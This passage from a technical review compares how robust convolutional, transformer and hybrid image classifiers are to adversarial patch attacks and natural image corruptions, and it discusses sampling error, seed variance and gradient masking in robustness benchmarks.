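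The same study measured how well performance in one kind of test predicts performance in another by averaging the absolute rank correlations between the five kinds of test, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The average was 0.74 for convolutional networks, 0.82 for attention-based ones and 0.87 for hybrids. An ℓ∞ score therefore predicts other scores somewhat less reliably for convolutional networks than for the other two types, although these averages also include tests on unmodified and naturally corrupted images.

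## Do patch attacks and natural image changes tell the same story?

Unlike ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, a patch attack lets the attacker change one or more small regions of an image in any way, so the change is usually visible. Natural image changes, such as fog, blur or an unusual artistic style, involve no attacker.

Researchers have compared ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on both patch attacks and natural image changes, mostly after normal training. Training ResNet-50 with the transformer's augmentation erased DeiT-S's lead against one patch attack, but DeiT-S kept most of its lead on natural changes even when ResNet-50 used the transformer's full training recipe.

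### The Texture Patch Attack

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that covers parts of an image with small squares of texture typical of another class. The attacker sees only the network's output scores. The researchers first built a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An agent uses reinforcement learning to choose where to put a square, which texture to use and which part of it to cut out. Its reward rises as the network's confidence in the correct class falls. If one square doesn't fool the network, a second agent adds another, and so on up to a set limit.

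The attack cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3% using up to eight textured squares, each covering 2% of the image. Adversarial training did not help much. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 with extra layers for removing noise kept 45.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, but only 1.3% under the textured squares.

Bai and colleagues used a weaker version of the attack, with at most four squares covering no more than 10% of the image. Under this attack, accuracy was 19.7% for the normally trained ResNet-50 and 47.7% for DeiT-S, although their clean accuracies were almost identical. They suspected the gap came from the heavy augmentation that only DeiT-S had received, so they retrained ResNet-50 with every combination of DeiT-S's three augmentations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

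| Network | Augmentation | Clean | Texture Patch Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment, MixUp | 75.7 | 31.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment, CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp, CutMix | 77.1 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-50 | all three | 76.4 | 48.6 |
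| DeiT-S | all three | 76.8 | 47.7 |

CutMix alone more than closed the gap. It pastes regions between images and mixes their labels in proportion to area, so the network learns to recognize partly covered objects and to let a small region from another class affect its prediction only slightly. The Texture Patch Attack relies on a few small squares of foreign texture determining the prediction, which this training discourages. MixUp blends whole images instead of pasting regions, which may be why it helped less.

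When ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are both trained with all three augmentations, which is the fairer comparison, their scores are less than a point apart. ResNet-50's best score, 52.4%, is 4.7 points above DeiT-S's, and its lead was 5.6 points when the attack could use ten squares. But that lead comes from comparing the best of eight settings for ResNet-50 with the only one reported for DeiT-S. Adding MixUp to CutMix lowered ResNet-50's score by 9.3 points, so DeiT-S might also do better without MixUp.

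CutMix is not a general defence, since it lowered robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks in Debenedetti and colleagues' recipe search.

### An attack aimed at attention

The Texture Patch Attack can only choose from a fixed dictionary, but an attacker who knows the network's weights can adjust every pixel in a patch. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this with patches aligned with the 16 × 16-pixel squares into which DeiT divides an image. Each patch covers about 0.5% of the image.

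Their attack first finds the patch that receives the most attention from the others in the network's fifth layer. It then changes the pixels of that patch, p, over 250 steps to increase

$$J = J_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{h,i} a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

Here J_CE is the cross-entropy loss, and a_p is the attention weight that patch i gives to patch p in attention operation h of layer l. The second term rewards the attacker for increasing attention to the altered patch, and α scales this term. ResNets have no attention weights, so the attack on them picks the patch whose pixels have the largest gradients and uses only the first term.

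Fu and colleagues also tested versions of the attack that limited the size of each change or the number of altered pixels. The table shows the normally trained networks' accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Attack | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 on the whole image, radius 0.001 | 53.70 | 35.00 |
| One patch, changes up to 8/255 | 66.83 | 51.16 |
| One patch, changes up to 128/255 | 14.50 | 24.64 |
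| One patch, no limit | 6.25 | 24.00 |
| 0.4% of pixels, all in one patch | 16.63 | 26.52 |
| 0.4% of pixels, anywhere in the image | 6.77 | 0.36 |

DeiT-S does better against weak or scattered changes, and ResNet-50 does better against strong changes concentrated in one patch. The adversarially trained DeiT-S led under Croce and Hein's 100-pixel attack, which fits this pattern because the attack could choose pixels anywhere in the image.

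Patch-Fool's attention-specific parts contributed fairly little. The 6.25% in the table comes from a test that used attention to choose the patch but left the attention term out of the loss. With a randomly chosen patch, DeiT-S still fell to 7.41%. Adding the attention term lowered the larger DeiT-B from 22.12% to 18.95%. Without it, DeiT-B was almost level with ResNet-152, which kept 22.64%, so the transformer's weakness is much clearer in the smaller pair.

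These were public networks with different training recipes, and DeiT-S was trained with CutMix while ResNet-50 was not. If CutMix helps against this attack too, the comparison understates how much more vulnerable DeiT-S is.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) removed that difference by training ResNet-50 with exactly the same recipe as DeiT-S. Among images that both networks had classified correctly, one adversarial patch caused DeiT-S to misclassify 61.5% and ResNet-50 to misclassify 30.6%. Two patches raised these fooling rates to 95.4% and 59.3%.

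Part of the transformer's weakness comes from the attacker's patch lining up with the grid of squares the transformer divides an image into. When Gu and colleagues placed the patch at random, so that it usually overlapped several of DeiT-S's squares, the fooling rate dropped to 47.9%. They report that DeiT was still the more vulnerable network.

Gu and colleagues also have better evidence than Fu and colleagues that attention is responsible. MLP-Mixer cuts images into patches like DeiT but has no attention, and one patch fooled it on only 31.4% of images, about the same as ResNet-50. Swin, which limits attention to local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. They also made DeiT's attention weights more even by dividing the attention scores by a constant above 1 before the softmax. This stops one patch from taking nearly all the attention, and made DeiT more robust with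 little loss of accuracy on clean images.

The two groups got opposite results for small changes. When Gu and colleagues changed one patch by up to about 8/255, they fooled DeiT-Ti, a smaller DeiT, on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. At the same limit, Fu and colleagues found ResNet-18 less robust, with 45.31% accuracy against 57.57% for DeiT-Ti. The results may differ because Gu and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 with the DeiT recipe, but the attacks were also different.

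Fu and colleagues also tested versions of ResNet-18 and DeiT-Ti adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. With one altered patch, ResNet-18 kept 23.48% accuracy and DeiT-Ti kept 22.48%. The gap was much wider after normal training, when they kept 12.66% and 4.01%. With two patches, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 11.58% and DeiT-Ti kept 6.25%. DeiT-Ti was more robust under PGD at 2/255, so the ranking still depended on the attack after adversarial training. None of these studies ran the same test on adversarially trained versions of the larger ResNet-50 and DeiT-S.

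### Natural image changes

Natural patch damage, such as noise or blur, reverses the ranking found with adversarial patches. When Gu and colleagues damaged 96 of an image's 196 patches, DeiT-S misclassified 7.4% of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%, with both models again trained using the same recipe. They suggest that attention explains both results, because it lets a transformer ignore an uninformative patch, but an attacker can design a patch that the transformer will not ignore.

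Bai and colleagues compared natural robustness on three sets of test images:

- ImageNet-A contains real photographs that are unusually hard to classify.
- ImageNet-C applies 75 artificial corruptions, such as blur and snow. Its score is an error rate relative to an older network, so lower is better.
- Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each image but keeps the shapes.

They trained every network normally for 100 epochs. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for ImageNet-C.

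| Network | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, full DeiT-S recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-50, distilled from DeiT-S | 76.7 | 5.2 | 54.2 | 9.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |
| DeiT-S, distilled from ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 10.9 | 49.3 | 11.9 |

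Giving ResNet-50 the full DeiT-S recipe barely helped. Even with the best recipe found, which used SGD, a cosine schedule, RandAugment and MixUp, ResNet-50 reached only about half of DeiT-S's accuracy on ImageNet-A. RandAugment with CutMix, the augmentation that worked best against texture patches, gave only 7.1% accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet, lower than without heavy augmentation.

Distillation did not transfer the advantage either. A ResNet-50 distilled from DeiT-S scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S distilled from a ResNet-50 that scored 4.5% reached 10.9%. Both students were about as robust as models of their own architecture usually were.

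Bai and colleagues also built a hybrid by feeding the output of a ResNet-18 into a small DeiT. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet, but did worse than DeiT-S. They concluded from these results that the transformer's "self-attention-like architectures" were the key to its robustness.

The gap remained when both networks were trained for longer, with the standard 300-epoch DeiT recipe. DeiT-S led ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A by 19.2% to 8.8%. But DeiT-S was also more accurate on ordinary images, so Bai and colleagues considered ResNet-101, which has similar clean accuracy, a fairer comparison. ResNet-101 reached 17.6% on ImageNet-A, which closed most of the gap, though it has twice as many parameters. On Stylized-ImageNet, DeiT-S still led by 15.1% to 11.9%.

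### Why a matched recipe doesn't isolate attention

If two networks trained with the same recipe still differ in robustness, the cause is probably in their architectures, but it may not be attention. DeiT-S also differs from ResNet-50 in its first layer, normalization, activation function and arrangement of blocks. The hybrid doesn't isolate the effect of attention either, because Bai and colleagues added whole transformer blocks to it.

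Pinto and colleagues tested the explanation by adding ConvNeXt, which has no attention. They used public networks, most of them pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so the training recipes were not matched. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings).

| Network | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
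| ConvNeXt-B | 52.6 | 62.5 | 48.6 |
| Swin-B | 49.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 24.2 | 43.2 | 18.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.2 | 64.6 | 50.1 |
| Swin-L | 59.5 | 64.2 | 48.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 47.1 | 61.5 | 46.0 |

ConvNeXt has the highest accuracy in five of the six comparisons, and Swin-L has the highest in the other. The overall conclusion that there is no clear winner also reflects tests of how reliable each network's confidence was, where the ranking changed from test to test. ViT-B/16's poor result is probably due more to its training than to attention, since its clean accuracy was only 78.0%, compared with 85.5% for ConvNeXt-B.

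Pretraining mattered more than the choice between ConvNeXt and Swin. ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A was 52.6% with ImageNet-21K pretraining and 35.8% without it, close to Swin-B's 34.4% without it.

Pinto and colleagues also point out that ImageNet-A is biased against ResNets, because its creators selected photographs that ResNets misclassified. The bias seems to depend on how the images are prepared. When Pinto and colleagues followed a software library's recommendations for each network instead of preparing all images in one standard way, a ResNet-50 variant's score on ImageNet-A rose from 11.0% to 26.9%, above ViT-B/16's 23.3%.

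### Closing the gap without attention

A more direct test came from Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the study it challenges. They trained all their small networks with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe and gave ResNets three features of transformers:

- A patch layer that cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, in place of the usual overlapping filters.
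- Larger filters, usually 11 × 11 instead of 3 × 3, so that each block combines information from a wider area.
- One activation layer and one normalization layer per block instead of three of each.

They started from four ResNet variants with depthwise convolutions and about the same computation per image as DeiT-S. The table shows one variant's results as the changes accumulate. All figures are percent accuracy except those for ImageNet-C.

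| Network | Clean | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| ResNet with depthwise convolutions | 79.7 | 10.6 | 50.1 | 41.3 | 29.1 |
| + patch layer | 78.5 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 32.0 |
| + 11 × 11 filters | 79.0 | 18.8 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 32.4 |
| + fewer activation and normalization layers | 79.4 | 18.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 33.0 |
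| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |

The patch layer accounted for most of the improvement. With all three changes, the network beat DeiT-S on all four tests of natural robustness, as did the other three variants. The best of those three reached 20.2% on Stylized-ImageNet and 48.7% on ImageNet-R, and it gained more from the last change than the network in the table did.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the distillation experiment, using DeiT-S as the teacher. The depthwise ResNet reached 10.2% on Stylized-ImageNet without the three changes and 20.1% with them. A convolutional student can therefore be as robust as DeiT-S, though the modified network reached 18.6% without a teacher.

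These results show that a network can match DeiT-S on these four tests without attention. Attention may still contribute to DeiT-S's own robustness, since different features could make different networks similarly robust. Testing that would require replacing DeiT-S's attention and changing nothing else, as Singh and colleagues' isotropic comparison roughly did for adversarial training.

The three changes narrowed but did not close the gap on ImageNet-A, where Bai and colleagues had found DeiT-S's largest relative lead. DeiT-S scored 19.9%, the four modified ResNets between 11.8% and 14.0%, and ResNet-50 7.0%. With test images 320 pixels wide instead of 224, DeiT-S rose to 23.6% and the modified ResNets to between 19.0% and 22.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that objects in ImageNet-A are smaller than usual, which would explain why larger images help. DeiT-S's remaining advantage on this test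 may come from attention or from any other remaining difference between the networks.

The best first layer also seems to depend on the kind of robustness. When Singh and colleagues trained ViT-S adversarially, it was always more robust to ℓ∞ attacks with a stem of small convolutions than with a patch layer. But in Wang and colleagues' normally trained models, the depthwise ResNet had a higher ImageNet-C error with the same kind of stem (48.4) than with a patch layer (44.3).

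## How large must a gap be before it means anything?

Several of the leads in the matched studies are smaller than two points. With convolutional stems and long training, ConvNeXt-T beat ViT-S by 1.4 points, and Swin-B beat ConvNeXt-B by 0.5. Gaps this small can come from the choice of test images, chance in training, or details of the training and testing unrelated to architecture.

### Sampling error

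Researchers measure robust accuracy on a limited number of images, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a network's true robust accuracy is p and the test has n images, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

Measured robust accuracy falls within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. For a robust accuracy near 35%, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points on the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images, 0.7 on RobustBench's standard 5,000 and 1.5 on a sample of 1,000.

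The ResNet-50 and DeiT-S from 2021 have scores from all three kinds of test. Bai and colleagues found ResNet-50 ahead by 0.01 points on the full validation set. Singh and colleagues list DeiT-S ahead by 1.02 points on the 5,000 images, and Croce and Hein found ResNet-50 ahead by 1.1 points on 1,000 images.

DeiT-S's 1.02-point lead over ResNet-50 on 5,000 images is compatible with its trailing by 5 images on the full set of 50,000. If the two networks had been tested on separate sets of 5,000 images, the standard error of the gap would be 0.96 points, so a gap of 1.02 would be unremarkable. The 5,000 images are part of the full set, and DeiT-S leads by 51 images on them. If the two groups' attacks were equally strong, ResNet-50 must therefore lead by 56 on the other 45,000. DeiT-S's lead seems to depend on which images are in the subset.

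A true difference of about 0.2 points in either direction could easily produce the tie on the full set, so the tie doesn't prove that the networks are equally robust.

Scores from different test sets are even harder to compare. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* scored a group of public networks on 1,000 images. Ten of them also have scores on the standard 5,000, and all ten did better on the 1,000, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. A network scored on the 1,000 could therefore lead one scored on the 5,000 by two points because of the images alone.

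### Testing both networks on the same images

Some images are hard for almost every network. When two networks face the same images, this shared difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out of the gap. Let b be the number of images that only the first network classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only the second does. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

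Only images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong count toward b and c, so the standard error shrinks as these disagreements become rarer. The table compares the standard errors, in points, for two networks near 35% robust accuracy. The last column assumes, for illustration, that they disagree on 15% of images.

| Test images | One score | Gap, separate images | Gap, same images |
|---|---|---|---|
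| 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 1.51 | 2.13 | 1.22 |

A paired test can therefore detect smaller differences. By the usual 5% standard, DeiT-S's lead of 51 images out of 5,000 would be significant if the networks disagreed on fewer than about 680 images, or 13.5%. ConvNeXt-T's 1.4-point lead over ViT-S, or 69 images, would be significant with up to about 1,240 disagreements, or 25%. The second condition is much easier to meet, so that lead is probably not due to luck in the choice of images.

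The published tables give only each network's total, so readers can't count the images on which the networks disagree. Researchers could easily fix this by publishing the result for every image.

### Variation between training runs

Training also involves chance, so two runs with the same recipe produce different networks. The random seed sets the order of the images, the augmentation, the starting point of each attack and the initial values of any weights that are not pretrained.

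For normal training, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites Picard, who found a standard deviation of 0.1 points across 50 seeds for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a gap of 0.5 points between the best and worst seeds. It also cites Jordan, who found that seeds with higher scores on one test set did no better on average on another. Keeping the best of several runs can therefore raise a reported score without producing a better network.

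Adversarial training seems to vary somewhat more from run to run. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) measured a standard deviation of 0.18 points under PGD-100 across five runs with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) found 0.6 and 0.7 points across four runs for two modified kinds of adversarial training on the same network and dataset. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) found 0.15 points on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found 0.2 to 0.7 points across three runs against attacks that change only a few pixels.

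The gap between two single runs varies √2 times as much as either score. With the standard deviations above, two equally robust networks could easily end up 0.4 points apart, and in the noisiest case 2 points apart.

These figures come mostly from small convolutional networks and small images. The matched ImageNet studies by Bai and colleagues, Debenedetti and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues all report a single robust accuracy for each setting, with no spread across seeds. The main reason is probably the compute required. Training the smallest of Debenedetti and colleagues' three XCiTs took 19.5 hours on 64 TPU cores, and the largest took 39 hours.

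Singh and colleagues' tests of minor training settings give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs on ImageNet. They retrained ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, both with stems, with a lower weight decay and with two other values of label smoothing, which softens the correct labels. These changes had almost no systematic effect, so the runs are close to repeats. ConvNeXt-T's four scores ranged from 47.2% to 47.5%, and ViT-S's from 44.0% to 44.2%. If different seeds vary as little as this, a 1.4-point lead is more than training noise. But each network's runs started from the same pretrained weights and may have used the same seed, so the true variation could be larger.

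A gap that favors the same architecture across settings is also evidence. ConvNeXt led ViT in 12 of Singh and colleagues' 13 pairs, which would be very unlikely if each result were a coin toss. The pairs are not fully independent, because they share test images and some starting weights, but random variation in single runs can't plausibly explain the whole pattern.

### Training budget and network size

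Repeating a run with new seeds does not remove the effects of choices built into the comparison. The table shows by how many points some of these choices changed robust accuracy in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

| Choice | Network | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Two training attack steps instead of one | ConvNeXt-T with stem | +1.1 |
| Three training attack steps instead of two | ConvNeXt-T with stem | +0.7 |
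| Three training attack steps instead of two | ConvNeXt-B with stem | +0.1 |
| Auto-PGD instead of PGD as the training attack | ConvNeXt-T | +1.1 |
| Best test image size instead of 224 pixels | ViT-S | +0.2 |
| Best test image size instead of 224 pixels | ConvNeXt-T | +0.8 |
| Best test image size instead of 224 pixels | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | +2.2 |

The type of training attack mattered as much as adding a second step. If two papers both report "two-step adversarial training" but use different types of attack, their results may differ by a point as a result.

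Training length and attack steps are easier to compare when combined into the number of passes through the network per image. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T with a stem reached 46.4% with 100 passes, while Debenedetti and colleagues' standard ConvNeXt-T reached 44.4% with 220. However, the 100 passes exclude the normal training that produced the first network's starting weights. Including it would remove most or all of the 120-pass difference.

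Network size can also be measured in more than one way. ConvNeXt-S has 29% more parameters than ViT-M but needs only 9% more operations per image. Parameters matter most when memory for the weights is limited, while operations matter more for the cost of training and running the network. A lead is more convincing if it holds whichever measure is used to match the networks.

### Test image size and choice of checkpoint

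Testing on larger images can change a verdict because some networks benefit much more than others, as Isotropic ConvNeXt-S did compared with ViT-S.

The benefit of larger images also depends on the attack radius. For ConvNeXt-B with a stem, increasing the image width from 224 to 320 pixels raised robust accuracy by 0.5 points at 4/255 but lowered it by 2.5 at 8/255. For ℓ2 attacks, a fixed radius becomes weaker as images grow, because the attacker must spread the same total change over more values. Singh and colleagues therefore increased the ℓ2 radius in proportion to image width, from 2 at 224 pixels to about 2.6 at 288.

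Researchers must also choose which checkpoint, or saved version of a network, to test. Adversarially trained networks can become less robust on new images late in training, so the last checkpoint is not always the best. Debenedetti and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under a one-step attack on the test set. This slightly inflates the score, since that checkpoint may have done well on those images by chance. Singh and colleagues avoided the problem by using 4,000 separate images to choose theirs.

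Using a one-step attack to choose a checkpoint is also risky, because the chosen checkpoint may resist only weak attacks. Singh and colleagues switched to a ten-step attack for their medium and large networks because several checkpoints had almost the same one-step scores.

### Attack strength

A weak attack overstates every network's robustness, but by different amounts. In Bai and colleagues' tests, DeiT-S led the ReLU version of ResNet-50 by 5.3 points under PGD-5, 8.1 under PGD-100 and 9.1 under AutoAttack. Debenedetti and colleagues' large and medium one-step XCiTs changed order when Auto-PGD replaced PGD-10, because the large one lost 6.1 points and the medium one only 3.9.

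A small gap between two networks can be misleading even when measured with 100 steps of PGD. On the 1,000 images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ConvNeXt-T with a stem led ViT-S with a stem by 3.3 points under PGD-100, but by only 0.6 under AutoAttack. One WideResNet-50-2 led XCiT-S12 by 2.4 points under PGD-100 but trailed it by 0.7 under AutoAttack.

Across all 17 networks in that comparison, the two attacks still gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.994. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.64 between AutoAttack and a weaker test on a much larger collection of networks. Most of those networks had almost no accuracy left under AutoAttack, so small differences could change their order. PGD-100 therefore seems good enough to sort adversarially trained networks into rough groups, but not to decide which of two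 networks is more robust when they differ by two or three points.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a network's gradients do not lead an attack to them. If one architecture is more prone to this, gradient-based attacks will make it look more robust than it is.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excluded three kinds of network for which this is a known problem: those with zero gradients, those that behave randomly at test time, and those that run an optimization loop to classify an image. Standard ResNets and vision transformers don't belong to any of these groups. But all the networks in the first RobustBench collection were variants of ResNet or WideResNet, so AutoAttack's good record there came from convolutional networks, and researchers still had to check that it worked on transformers.

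One check uses AutoAttack's gradient-free component, Square Attack, which should rarely succeed where gradient-based attacks have failed, because it uses less information. AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than another 0.2 points. Croce and colleagues describe a network whose robust accuracy was reported as 52.4% in the original paper but measured at 18.5% by AutoAttack. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered it further, to 7.4%.

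Other checks change the strength of the attack. Robust accuracy should fall to about zero as the radius grows, and extra steps or random starts should make little difference once the attack is strong. Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT passed these checks. Its accuracy fell steadily to about zero at a radius of 16/255. For both XCiT-S12 and ResNet-50, 20 attacks from different random starts reached almost the same loss, and the loss stopped rising by about 100 steps.

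Automated checks for gradient masking are also becoming available. A test in *Auto-ART* (2026) detected 11 of 12 configurations known to have it, but 12 cases are too few to estimate reliably how often the test would miss it.

Across the 17 public networks, moving from PGD-100 to AutoAttack lowers accuracy by an average of 3.3 points for the seven convolutional networks and 2.7 for the ten transformers, counting XCiT as a transformer. The drop ranges from 1.1 to 6.0 points among the convolutional networks, a much wider spread than the difference between the two averages. This rough comparison shows little sign that masking favours transformers, but masking could still be a problem in a single network of either kind.

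### A checklist for comparisons

These checks apply both to reading a published comparison and to running a new one:

- Convert the gap into a number of images. On 5,000 images, treat a gap of less than one point as a tie unless a paired test shows otherwise.
- Test both networks on the same images, and publish the result for each image.
- Repeat at least the closest pairs with new seeds. Five runs per network cut the error from training by more than half.
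- Report both parameters and operations per image, and see whether the winner depends on which one is matched.
- Match the training attack, its number of steps and the total passes per image, including any pretraining.
- Give both networks the same number of tuning runs, and list the settings tried for each. If possible, train both with both recipes.
- Choose checkpoints by the same rule for both networks, using a multi-step attack on images outside the test set.
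- Report results at the training image size, even if larger images give better scores.
- Use AutoAttack for the main result, and check both networks for gradient masking.
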